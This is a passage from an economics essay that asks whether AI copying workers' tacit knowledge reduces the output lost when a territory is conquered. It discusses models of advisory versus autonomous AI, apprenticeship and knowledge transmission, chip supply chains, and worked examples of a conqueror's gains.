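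In their model, AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it lets them solve hard problems without an expert. The customer-support results fit this prediction, since beginners gained most from advice. AI that can also work alone leads to higher total output, but the most knowledgeable people benefit most. A conqueror whose experts had fled would gain from either kind of AI, and the advisory kind would let it make better use of the ordinary workers who stayed.

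Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, which may not be true in an occupied country. A conqueror could seize data centres as easily as factories, but it would struggle to replace their chips if other countries banned chip sales. AI would then free the conqueror from relying on local experts but make it more dependent on the chip supply chain, one of the longest in the world.

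### Who trains the next expert

AI copies knowledge that people learned from other people. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens when machines take over the work through which beginners learn. In the model, beginners do routine tasks for an expert, acquire the expert's skill and later train beginners of their own. They accept low wages in return for this training, but their wages cannot fall below zero. They also cannot borrow to pay for a better teacher, because a lender cannot seize a skill, as in Hart and Moore's theory of debt.

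When machines do more of the routine tasks, output rises at once. But the best experts then need fewer beginners, so some beginners work for less skilled experts instead, and the best methods spread more slowly. This can happen even if the total number of jobs for beginners does not fall. In a hypothetical economy where automation raises output by 10 percent but lowers annual growth from 2 to 1.5 percent, output would fall below what it would have been without automation after about 19 years.

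Growth can instead rise if machines save experts so much time that they take on more projects, and so more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, because young workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to it. He calls that evidence preliminary, and nobody has yet tracked whom those workers now learn from.

A copy may therefore go out of date. At the American software company, even the best staff followed the AI's suggestions more over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that later versions of the AI may be less able to solve new problems if top performers contribute fewer ideas of their own. A conqueror that kept an AI but lost the people who had trained it might face the same decline as the Chinese steelworks that received Soviet machines but no training.

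### What AI has learned so far

AI has learned the most from work that leaves a digital record. It has made the most progress with the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins calls relational, which people could have put into words but did not. It has learned much less bodily skill, partly because cameras record movement better than force.

The harder case is knowledge that people acquire only by living or working in a community. Customer support provides some evidence that AI can learn this too, because knowing when to reassure an angry customer depends on how people in general behave. But the AI learned from a community that was still working and producing new examples, which it would need if customers, products or laws changed. SK's craftsman project will be a better test, if the company publishes results, because a wrong decision to keep a plant running is expensive and easy to identify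 later.

### What a copy is worth to a conqueror

If AI can do part of the work of people who leave or refuse to cooperate, conquest destroys less output. In the earlier worked example with the higher holding cost, the conqueror gained 35 a year from a rich economy that lost 60 percent of its output. If AI cut the loss to 40 percent, the gain would rise to 65.

But if an occupier can copy a skill, other countries can too. If AI made the skill available everywhere, the territory's products would face more competition and sell for less. If this cut the value of its output before the conquest by a third, from 500 to about 333, the conqueror's gain would return to 35. Copying therefore weakens the restraint on conquest less than it first appears to, and may not weaken it at all if the skill becomes widely available around the world.

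An invader may also fail to get a copy of a trained model, because its owner can delete the file or move it abroad. If local firms use a model that runs in another country, the provider can cut them off. Some developers, however, publish their models for anyone to download. An attacker can use such a model in captured territory but does not need to invade to get it.

The country in most danger is therefore one whose skills the attacker's own AI can already replace, but whose land, machines or location the attacker still wants. Its people could no longer use those skills to bargain. At present, AI is more likely to replace skills in routine office work than in advanced chipmaking, where it still relies on experienced engineers and on equipment that a conqueror might be unable to buy.
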